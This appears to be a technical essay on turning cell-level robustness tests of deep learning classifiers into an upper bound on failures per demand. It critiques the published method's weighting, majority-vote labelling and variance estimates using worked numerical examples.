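# Combining cell-level robustness estimates into an upper bound on failures per demand

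## What the bound claims and what it is built from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed set of classes. When safety depends on the answer, as when an underwater robot must recognise a pipeline before getting too close, operators and regulators want to know how often the classifier will be wrong in use. The standard measure of this in software reliability engineering is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a random demand from its intended use. A demand is an input the system must respond to correctly.

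Nobody can test every input, so a system's probability of failure per demand (pfd) stays unknown, but an assessor can publish an upper bound on it with a confidence level. In 2021, researchers at the University of Liverpool and partner institutions proposed computing such a bound for classifiers from robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input change the output. The assessor divides the input space into small cells, estimates the failure probability in each, and adds up the results, weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use. We still need to judge whether such a bound is tighter than its evidence allows.

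### Demands and the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call the pfd of a classifier its probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, and write it $\lambda$. The definition is an integral over the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all possible inputs:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

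Here $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier mislabels the input $x$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. The integral is the total probability of the inputs that the classifier mislabels. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), who extended the method, also interpret $\lambda$ as a frequency in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. It is the long-run share of inputs that the classifier would mislabel if they were drawn independently from the operational profile.

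The pmi therefore depends on both the classifier and its use. The same network can have a low pmi in one harbour and a high one in another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with software faults. Removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years lowers it by 0.2. Counting faults, or misclassified images in an arbitrarily composed test set, therefore does not give a pfd. The older solution is statistical testing, which Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define as testing with cases from a random process that reproduces the probabilities of actual use.

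The assessor also has to decide what counts as one demand. A camera passing an object delivers dozens of nearly identical frames, and a classifier that mislabels one will probably mislabel the next. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view, so that they can treat the images as independent. In a safety claim, they also count a misclassification as a failure only if it matters for safety.

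### Two probabilities in one claim

The finished claim is that pmi is below the required bound $P_{req}$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It goes into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues derive $P_{req}$ from the needs of the whole system. They start from hazards such as a collision and work down a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into system failures, to the rate of misclassification that the system can tolerate.

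$P_{req}$ limits how often the classifier fails, and the confidence level concerns how far the evidence supports that limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, separate the two as aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, since nobody knows which demand will come next or whether it will trigger a fault, while epistemic uncertainty is in the assessor's knowledge of the pfd. More testing reduces the epistemic uncertainty but does not change the pfd.

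The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, which Bishop and colleagues recount, shows the trade-off between the strictness of a bound and confidence in it. The reactor's software-based protection system had to meet a pfd no worse than $10^{-4}$, and industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then found that $10^{-3}$ would be sufficient, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted the software system on the weaker figure, which extensive operational testing later supported with high confidence. Relaxing the requirement made it easier to be confident that the system met it, but did not change the system's true pfd. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody at the time could say how confident the assessors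 were in either figure.

A claim can also fail only because the estimate is too uncertain. Zhao imagines an acceptance rule that requires the 95% upper bound on a failure probability to be below 2.5%. If the tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the system does not pass, even though the tests do not show that its true failure probability is above 2.5%.

A confidence level covers only the uncertainty that enters its calculation. Bishop and colleagues note that if a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, simple statistics support a pfd below $10^{-3}$ at 99% confidence. But this calculation assumes that the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a response was correct, makes no mistakes, and that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in use. Doubt about either assumption should lower an assessor's confidence, by an amount that is much harder to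 compute and is usually left to expert judgement. The cell method needs more assumptions than this simple test, so the gap between the calculated confidence and the warranted one could be larger.

### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 independent demands from its operational profile and labels all of them correctly. Littlewood and Strigini describe the usual model for such data as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with a constant but unknown failure probability $p$, which the assessor must infer from the successes and failures.

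An upper confidence bound is a limit produced by a procedure that covers the true value in at least a stated share of repetitions. If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is $p$, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of $p \approx 0.00299$, or about 0.003. If the true pfd were higher, 1,000 straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure over many hypothetical repetitions. The calculation treats the pfd as a fixed number and assigns it no probability.

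A credible bound is a limit below which the true value of $p$ lies with a stated posterior probability, given the data and a prior (a distribution for $p$ before the tests). After 1,000 tests without a failure, a uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives a 95% credible bound that solves $(1-p)^{1001} = 0.05$, which is about 0.003. The uniform prior has the same effect as one more successful test. That may be why Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 demands for their 99% claim, where the classical calculation needs 4,603.

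The near-agreement depends on the prior. A Beta(½, ½) prior, another common choice, puts more belief close to 0 and 1. With the same 1,000 successes, it lowers the 95% credible bound by a third, to about 0.0019. To lower the confidence bound to 0.001, an assessor would have to run more tests, for a total of 2,995 without a failure, according to the Python library `reliability`.

With a credible bound, it also makes sense to ask for the probability that the next demand fails, taking both kinds of uncertainty together. Say an expert is 99% sure that the pfd is below $10^{-3}$ and will commit to nothing else. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of the expert's belief is that the system always fails. Bishop and colleagues show that the probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as $x + y - xy$, where $x = 0.01$ is the doubt and $y = 0.001$ is the claimed bound. This is about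 0.011, or eleven times the claimed bound.

It is unclear which of the two the cell method gives. Zhao and colleagues call it a confidence bound throughout, but they give $\lambda$ itself a mean, a variance and a normal distribution, as one would for a posterior, yet state no prior.

### Cells and their correct labels

A cell $c_i$ is a small region of the input space, assumed to have one correct label $y_i$. The cell weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that a demand falls in the cell, which is the integral of the operational profile over $c_i$. The cell failure probability $\lambda_i$ is the chance of misclassifying a random input from the cell.

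Robustness research estimates something close to $\lambda_i$, but not identical to it. A region's robustness score is usually the probability that a random input from the region receives a given label. Researchers often take that label from the classifier's own output at the region's centre, in which case the score measures whether the output is stable. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" whatever the input. It is perfectly robust in every region because its output never changes, but if one demand in ten shows a dog, its pmi is 0.9.

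Robustness tests can support a reliability claim only if they count agreement with the correct label. The source papers call robustness in this stricter sense "astuteness" and its complement, the cell failure probability, "unastuteness". For the dog classifier, $\lambda_i$ is 0 in every cell that shows a dog and 1 in every other cell, and weighting these values by $\mathrm{Op}_i$ gives the correct value of 0.9. The stricter definition requires the assessor to know the correct label of every cell, including cells from which nobody has seen an example.

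### The four steps

Splitting the input space to estimate reliability is older than deep learning. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) combines random test results with information about the input distribution and a Bayesian prior. An assessor can adjust its formulas when the assumed input distribution changes. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) partitions the input space of web services and uses two-stage Bayesian inference to allow for an operational profile that differs from the one in testing or keeps changing. Zhao and colleagues name this work as their inspiration. They kept the partition but made its parts very small, ran robustness tests in each part, and used point estimates and variances instead of Bayesian inference.

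Zhao and colleagues take their running example from a public challenge on AI dependability set by Siemens Mobility. The data are labelled points on the unit square, drawn from a distribution that the contestants do not know. Contestants must train a classifier on these points and then state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next random point. If the points stand for traffic lights, calling a red one green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake only reduces performance. Zhao and colleagues count both as failures.

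1. Partition. The cells must be small enough that none contains two correct labels. The smallest distance between points with different labels gives an estimate of 0.004013 for the safe size, and Zhao and colleagues choose cells with a side of 0.004. This cuts the square into 250 × 250 cells, 62,500 in all, each with an area of 0.000016.
2. Weigh. A kernel density estimate, a smooth estimate of a distribution made by placing a small bump on every data point, stands in for the unknown operational profile. The weight of a cell is the estimated density at its centre times its area. The bumps are Gaussian with a bandwidth of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell.
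3. Test each cell. The assessor draws random points from the cell, runs the classifier on them and records the share of wrong labels. A cell with data points in it takes its correct label from them. For an empty cell, the classifier's own outputs on the random points decide the label by majority vote. If a cell turns out to contain data points with conflicting labels, its failure probability is set to 1, which is the cautious choice.
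4. Assemble. The assessor multiplies each cell's failure probability by its weight, sums the products, carries the uncertainty of the parts into the sum, and reads off an upper bound at the chosen confidence level.

The third step makes the method attractive because every random point inherits the label of its cell, so only computing time limits the number of tests. In ordinary statistical testing, somebody has to establish the correct answer for each of the 1,000 or 2,995 demands. Zhao and colleagues describe the third step as enlarging the test set with new cases around the original ones. However, the new cases do not come from the operational profile, and only the weights connect them to actual use.

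For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so it is impossible to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore build small regions around images derived from the dataset, estimate each region's weight in a compressed version of the input space, and test a random sample of the regions.

### What the method assumes

Dong and colleagues number seven assumptions. An eighth, that successive demands are independent, is part of their definition of the pmi.

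| Assumption | What depends on it | Bears on aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels are stable within some distance, and the existing data suffice to estimate it | Cell size | No |
| The dataset statistically represents the operational profile | Cell weights | Yes |
| All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label | Cell labels | No |
| In every cell the classifier does better than random guessing | Labels of empty cells | No |
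| Inputs within a cell follow a uniform distribution | Cell failure probabilities | No |
| All cell failure probabilities and cell weights are independent unknowns | Variance of the sum | Yes |
| For images, the sampling of regions is the main source of uncertainty, and errors within each region are negligible | Variance of the sum | Yes |
| Successive demands are independent | Meaning of the pmi, and how much a set of tests is worth | Yes |

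If an assumption marked "No" fails, it can still ruin the bound through the cell estimates. The cell size in the running example is only about 0.3% smaller than the smallest observed distance, which can shrink but not grow as points are added. Dong and colleagues accept this and suggest redoing the partition when the estimate of that distance has changed significantly.

The vote in empty cells worries me-too assessors less than it should, because it looks like a technicality.

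For an empty cell, the procedure treats the classifier's most common prediction over random points as the correct label and counts the other predictions as failures. With two labels, the estimated failure probability therefore cannot exceed one half, and a cell that the classifier gets wrong everywhere gets an estimate of zero. These errors always lower the total, and the confidence level does not account for them. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption that this label is correct is strong if the input space contains regions where the classifier does worse than random labelling. They propose paying people to label such regions, which would first require a way to detect them.

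Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights may be wrong, because developers often collect balanced numbers of training examples per class so that the classifier performs well on all of them, and such a dataset does not represent the operational profile. They suggest correcting this by reweighting the data or adding synthetic examples, using expert knowledge or records from similar products.

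Both papers describe the assumption that the cell estimates are independent as hard to justify in practice, and make it largely for mathematical tractability. Zhao and colleagues still consider the method useful as a first approximation, and point out that earlier partition models, including those of Miller and colleagues and Pietrantuono and colleagues, make the same assumption. Independence removes every covariance term from the variance of the sum, and the published bound exceeds the estimate by a multiple of the square root of that variance.

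## Weight the cells and add them up

The margin that the published bound adds to the estimated pmi covers only random scatter, so it does not correct an estimate that is systematically too low.

### From the integral to a sum

The pmi is the integral of $I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)$ over all inputs. The cells cover the input space without overlapping, so an assessor can integrate over each cell separately and add the results. Inside cell $c_i$, the density $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ equals the cell weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$ times $\mathrm{Op}(x \mid x \in c_i)$, the density of inputs given that the demand falls in that cell. The weight is the same for every input in the cell, so it moves out of the integral:

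$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i \int_{c_i} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x \mid x \in c_i)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the law of total probability. If the assessor knows every weight and every cell failure probability, the sum equals the pmi exactly, whether there are four cells or 62,500. The sum would be exact with large cells too, but the method needs small cells for the labels.

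The derivation requires $\lambda_i$ to refer to inputs as they occur in use, but Dong and colleagues draw the test inputs uniformly from the cell. This hardly matters for the smooth profile they estimate in the running example, because one bandwidth from a data point, the height of that point's bump changes by only about 2% across a cell. The true profile could be rougher than the estimated one.

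### An example with four cells

Suppose an input space has four cells, and the assessor runs 1,000 tests in each.

| Cell | Weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$ | Failures in 1,000 tests | Estimated $\lambda_i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| D | 0.05 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 23 | | 0.0016 |

The estimated pmi is 0.0016, or one failure in 625 demands. Cell D receives 5% of demands but contributes more than 60% of the total. Dividing the 23 failures by the 4,000 tests would give 0.00575, which is 3.6 times as high, because cell D received a quarter of the tests.

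Weighting also makes the test results reusable. Another operator may have the same classifier but the reverse proportions of demands, with 5% in cell A and half in cell D. This operator can calculate its estimated pmi, 0.01075, without testing the classifier again.

Cell A adds nothing to the sum, although it receives half of the demands. It had no failures in 1,000 tests, but its true failure probability could still be above zero. If it were 0.001, the pmi would rise by 0.0005, or almost a third.

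### Weights from a density estimate

In practice the assessor has to estimate the weights from data. For $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and a bandwidth $h$, Dong and colleagues print the kernel density estimate as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump. In the running example, a density of 1.5 at the centre of a cell, times the cell's area of 0.000016, gives a weight of 0.000024.

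Since every demand falls in some cell, the weights must sum to one. If they sum to 0.9, the calculation leaves out a tenth of the demands, which has the same effect as assuming the classifier never fails on them. Nothing else in the procedure would reveal the omission, because the result still looks like a plausible small probability.

The check is worth making because the printed formula is wrong for data with more than one dimension. It divides by $nh$, but data with $d$ dimensions need $nh^d$. On the unit square with a bandwidth of 0.2, the printed divisor makes the whole density integrate to 0.2, so the pmi comes out five times too low. The published results do not contain this error. With the wrong divisor, the density could not exceed 0.8 anywhere, so weighting would have lowered the estimate for the running example, but it raised the estimate.

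A loss of weight at the edges is harder to rule out. Part of a Gaussian bump with a bandwidth of 0.2 falls outside the square of side 1, and there are no cells there. Even a bump in the centre has only 97.5% of its volume inside the square, and a bump in a corner has about a quarter. The weights in the running example therefore sum to at most 0.975, and they would sum to about 0.71 if the data were evenly spread. Dividing every weight by the total corrects this, but Dong and colleagues do not mention that step. If they left it out, their estimate for the running example should be at least 0.00501 instead of 0.00489, which would put it above their 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899.

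Rescaling is right for the running example because the Siemens challenge has no inputs outside the square. If a system may receive inputs outside all the cells, the assessor should instead add a cell for them, with a failure probability of 1 unless there is evidence for a lower one.

### Estimates for the synthetic datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the sum to three synthetic datasets on the unit square: the running example, a sparse dataset called DS-1 and a dense one called DS-2. For comparison, they report the test error (the share of held-out data points that the classifier mislabels) and the unweighted average of the cell failure probabilities.

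| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Unweighted cell average | Estimated pmi | Estimated pmi ÷ unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 1.64 |
| DS-1 | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 1.03 |
| DS-2 | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 1.11 |

All cells of a dataset have the same volume, so the ratio in the last column is the average estimated density where the classifier fails, on a scale where a uniform profile has density 1 everywhere. In the running example, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and the data are densest. Weighting therefore raises the estimate from 0.002982 to 0.004891. The profile of DS-1 is nearly flat, so weighting changes the estimate little.

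All three estimates are lower than the test error, and the DS-1 estimate is lower by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the classifiers are robust, and describe the estimated pmi as a middle point between the cell average and the test error. But their method assumes that the dataset represents the operational profile. If it does, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, and the two figures should agree apart from chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in DS-1, because if its pmi were 0.00829, even a test set of 100 points would produce eight or more errors only about twice in a million trials.

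The majority vote in empty cells could produce such a gap. Suppose the profile is uniform and the true boundary between two classes is a vertical line at 0.500, but the classifier's boundary is at 0.510. The classifier mislabels a strip 0.010 wide, so its pmi is 0.010. Now cut the square into cells 0.004 wide, with no data points in or near the strip. In the two columns of cells between 0.500 and 0.508, the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere, so that answer wins the vote and is treated as correct, and the tests find no failures. Failures appear only in the column from 0.508 to 0.512, which the classifier's boundary cuts in half. Half of the random points there count as failures, so the estimated pmi is 0.002, a fifth of the true value.

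Strictly, the assumption that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell excludes this case. But a classifier violates that assumption if its boundary is off by more than the width of one cell, which is 0.4% of the square's width in the running example.

### Sampling regions around images

Dong and colleagues tried the sampled version of the method on two standard image datasets, MNIST (70,000 images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images in ten classes).

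1. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. It reduces each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16.
2. They fit a kernel density estimate to the compressed images. The density at each image becomes its weight $w_i$.
3. They rebuild each image and surround it with a region in which every pixel may change by up to 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Both limits are below the smallest distance that they measured between images with different labels.
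4. They draw $k$ of these regions at random, with replacement, and estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ in each.
5. They take the weighted average

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes a constant error in the density harmless, because it cancels.

They assessed two classifiers per dataset, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions altered to mislead the classifier.

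| Dataset | Training | Regions $k$ | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 70,000 | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 70,000 | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 25,000 | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 25,000 | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

Adversarial training lowers the estimated pmi by a factor of 2.7 on MNIST and 3.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it also nearly doubles the test error, so an assessor judging by test error would prefer the normally trained classifier. That classifier handles images with random changes in every pixel badly, and the regions contain such images. This should count against it only if such images occur in use.

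Dong and colleagues publish the estimates for two robots only as curves. The results for their simulated underwater vehicle resemble those for CIFAR-10, with a fairly flat profile. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel the gain in robustness.

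The most surprising figure is for the normally trained MNIST classifier, whose estimated pmi is a fiftieth of its test error. The density weights are the main reason. When Dong and colleagues computed the average with equal weights, it came out above the test error, so the density weights alone lower the estimate by a factor of about fifty or more. The choice of images could also account for part of the difference, since 70,000 is the size of the whole dataset, including the 60,000 training images, on which this classifier has an error of only 0.0051.

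Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile.

### Counting the profile twice

The sampled regions surround data points, which the method assumes follow the operational profile. If one kind of image makes up 90% of demands, it makes up about 90% of the sampled regions. Weighting each region by its density therefore counts the profile twice.

Take two parts of an input space with equal volume. The common part receives 90% of the demands, and the classifier never fails there. The rare part receives 10%, and the classifier fails on a tenth of them. The true pmi is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. A representative sample of 100 data points has 90 in the common part and 10 in the rare part. Because the volumes are equal, the densities are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and the printed formula gives

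$$\hat\lambda = \frac{90 \times 0.9 \times 0 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{90 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.1}{82} \approx 0.0012$$

This is about an eighth of the true pmi. A larger sample does not help, because the formula converges to the same wrong value. Writing $\lambda(x)$ for the failure probability in the region around $x$, the limit for large $k$ is

$$\frac{\int \lambda(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)^2\,dx}{\int \mathrm{Op}(x)^2\,dx} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \int \lambda(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

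In the example with four cells, assuming equal volumes, squaring the weights turns the estimate of 0.0016 into 0.0005.

Squaring the density gives common inputs too much weight. For example, if the operational profile were a normal distribution, its square would have the shape of a normal distribution with the same centre and half the variance. The formula would then estimate the pmi for an environment in which unusual inputs are much rarer than in actual operation.

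The error makes the estimate too low if the classifier fails more often where demands are rare, and too high if it fails more often where they are common. Classifiers tend to do worse on unusual images because their training data contains few similar ones, so an underestimate is more likely. The fiftyfold drop on MNIST fits this explanation.

Density weights can be defended as belonging to cells and not to data points if every cell in the population has the same chance of selection. Zhao (2021), in the workshop slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, describes the calculation as a weighted average over a population of cells, based on a limited sample from it. But Dong and colleagues draw from a list with one region per data point, so crowded parts of the input space have many entries and sparse parts have few. This is true even if no two regions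 overlap, and in the example above the 90 regions in the common part could all be separate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a list built from data can be biased, and recommend checking it and rebuilding it if necessary. Their variance formula covers only the limited number of draws, not this bias.

### The correct weights

The weight of a sampled region should be proportional to its probability in use divided by its chance of selection.

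| How the assessor draws the regions | Correct weight |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from all cells of equal volume | Proportional to $\mathrm{Op}_i$ |
| Around data points that follow the operational profile | Equal for all |
| Around data points with a different density $q(x)$ | Proportional to $\mathrm{Op}(x)/q(x)$ |

If the data follow the operational profile, the correct estimate is therefore the plain average of the $k$ failure probabilities. In the example with a common and a rare part, this gives the correct value, $10 \times 0.1 / 100 = 0.01$. The kernel density estimate leads to the same answer. Drawing a random input from it means picking a data point uniformly at random and adding noise in the shape of the bump, so equal weights on the data points already represent the estimated profile, apart from the noise.

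Dong and colleagues computed this plain average for all their image classifiers, but they present it for comparison, saying that it equals the pmi only if the operational profile is flat. That condition applies to an average over all cells of the input space, but not to an average over regions around data points, because the selection of those regions already reflects the profile.

The correction matters most for MNIST. Dong and colleagues report that the plain average for the normally trained classifier is above the test error, so the corrected estimate is above 0.0235 rather than the published 0.000474. An operator who needs a pmi below 0.001 would accept the classifier based on the published estimate but reject it based on the corrected one. On CIFAR-10 the weights are more even, and the plain average is closer to the published 0.3152. For the adversarially trained classifiers, Dong and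 colleagues report plain averages below the test errors of 0.0212 on MNIST and 0.1628 on CIFAR-10.

Equal weights are wrong if the data do not follow the profile. CIFAR-10 has exactly 6,000 images in each class, and few applications have such balanced demands. Suppose ships make up 10% of the images but only 1% of the demands. Each region around a ship should then have a weight of 0.1 and every other region a weight of 1.1, assuming the images within each group are representative. The assessor has to take the 1% figure from a source outside the dataset, such as operating records. A density fitted to the dataset cannot provide that figure, because it only estimates $q(x)$.

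One experiment could count in favour of the published formula, but too little is reported to tell. Dong and colleagues applied their method to CORONET, a decision-tree tool that predicts how severe Covid-19 will be in patients with cancer, and the result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 simple Monte Carlo samples. They do not state which distribution they drew the samples from or how uneven the weights were. If the simulation used the same weights, or if the weights were nearly equal, the estimates would agree even though the formula counts the profile twice.

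The formula as printed counts the profile twice, but the code that Dong and colleagues released could draw or weight the regions differently. The example with a common and a rare part is a quick way to test any implementation. The result will be near 0.0012 if the implementation counts the profile twice and near 0.01 if it does not.

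## Put an interval on each cell's failure probability

The sum needs a failure probability for each cell as well as a weight. Tests can only estimate that probability, so each cell should have both an estimate and a variance or upper limit showing how far the true value could lie above it. If the variance or upper limit is too small, the published bound will be too low, even if all the weights are correct.

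### Simple sampling and the zero-failure problem

For their two-dimensional datasets, Zhao and colleagues use simple Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is the share of $n$ random points that the classifier mislabels, and its variance comes from the same data. With $I_j$ equal to 1 if it mislabels the $j$-th point and 0 otherwise, they are

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I_j, \qquad \hat V_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I_j-\hat\lambda_i\right)^2 = \frac{\hat\lambda_i\,(1-\hat\lambda_i)}{n-1}$$

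They then treat the estimate as normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies when $n$ is large. A lower failure probability requires a larger $n$, because the approximation is poor until the tests have produced a fair number of failures.

If a cell's true failure probability is 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The estimated failure probability and its estimated variance are then both zero, so an upper bound calculated from them is zero at any confidence level. A nominal 95% upper bound therefore covers the true value in fewer than 10% of repetitions. Most of the remaining repetitions have exactly one failure, which makes both estimates about ten times too high.

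The variance formula is correct on average. In a sum over thousands of similar cells, the few variances that are too high offset the many zeros. This does not help if a few cells carry most of the weight, or if failures are so rare that no cell shows one.

### The exact limit

The remedy for a single cell is the calculation that gave the confidence bound for 1,000 successful demands. For $n$ tests without a failure and a confidence of $1-\alpha$, it gives the upper limit

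$$p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 100 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.03. It is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson limit. With $k$ failures, the limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

The limit is valid for any number of tests. The table compares it with the normal approximation (the estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations) for the earlier example of four cells with 1,000 tests each.

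| Cell | Weight | Failures | Normal 95% limit | Exact 95% limit | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0047 | 0.0006 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0063 | 0.0003 |
| D | 0.05 | 20 | 0.0273 | 0.0289 | 0.0001 |

With 20 failures, the two limits nearly agree. The problem is cell A, which receives half of all demands but is assigned no uncertainty by the variance formula. Under the exact limit, it could contribute up to 0.0015 to the pmi, almost as much as the whole estimate of 0.0016.

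Since the tests take only computing time, the assessor can run more of them in the cells with the most weight. About 15,000 tests in cell A without a failure would reduce its possible contribution to 0.0001. However, adding up the exact limits of thousands of cells would be far too pessimistic, so the assessor also needs a sensible rule for combining them. The assessor could also give each cell a prior, which keeps its uncertainty above zero even when no test fails.

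When a cell has only one failure, as cell B does, its failure probability is very uncertain. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a slope-stability study, one failure in 1,000 plain samples gave a two-sided interval from 0.00018 to 0.0056. The upper end is about 31 times the lower. The study also used importance sampling, which draws more points from where failures are likely and gives those points less weight to compensate. With 300 samples, this narrowed the interval to between 0.00065 and 0.0012.

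Importance sampling requires a good idea of where the failures are. If it rarely draws some kinds of input, those inputs get very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) prevents this by mixing the targeted distribution with the ordinary one, which keeps the weights below a known maximum. Importance sampling is also known to work badly with many dimensions, so it is harder to use on images.

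### Multilevel splitting

For that reason, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, chose multilevel splitting, which structural engineers call subset simulation. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. For every input $x$ they calculate $s(x)$, the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label minus its score for the correct label. The classifier fails when $s(x) \ge 0$. With rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the failure probability is a product:

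$$\lambda_i = P(s \ge L_1)\times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\times\dots\times P(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

If every factor is about a tenth, a few thousand points are enough to estimate each one. The procedure finds the levels as it goes along:

1. Draw $N$ points uniformly from the cell and calculate their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that a tenth of the points reach. The first factor is then 0.1.
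3. Discard the other points and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ points again.
4. Move every copy by many small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the cell or takes the score below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the cell above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new points. Once the classifier mislabels at least a tenth of them, record that share as the last factor.
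6. Multiply the factors.

The procedure would never end if the cell contained no failures, so Webb and colleagues stop it and return zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. This zero means only that the estimate would have been below the minimum, and doesn't prove that the cell's failure probability is zero.

Splitting finds failures that plain sampling misses. Webb and colleagues tried both on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 properties that the network was known to violate for some inputs. Plain sampling with ten billion points found no violation for eight of the properties, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

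### Cell estimates near $10^{-19}$

Dong and colleagues used this estimator for their image classifiers. For a cell around one MNIST image, they report a failure probability of $5.85\times10^{-19}$ for the normally trained classifier and $1.93\times10^{-22}$ for the adversarially trained one. When a tenth of the points survive each level, the first figure is the product of eighteen factors of 0.1 and a final factor of 0.585. At that probability, plain sampling would need more than $10^{18}$ points to produce one failure on average.

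They give no intervals for these figures. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, lists formulas that an assessor could use to calculate one. If a share $p_0$ of the points survives each of $m$ full levels and a share $r_0$ passes the last, the relative variance is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)}{\lambda_i^2} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(m\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}+\frac{1-r_0}{r_0}\right)$$

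Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points in most of their experiments. With that many points, $m=18$ and $p_0=0.1$, the standard deviation is only about 13% of the estimate. Central limit theorems for such estimators, including one proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015), justify normal intervals when $N$ is large.

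The idealized formula assumes that the points at every level are independent draws from the part of the cell above that level. In practice they are copies of a few survivors, and they stay close to where they started if step 4 moves them too little. Webb and colleagues found that keeping too large a share of the points at each level biased the estimates, and that CIFAR-10 needed more moves than MNIST for similar accuracy.

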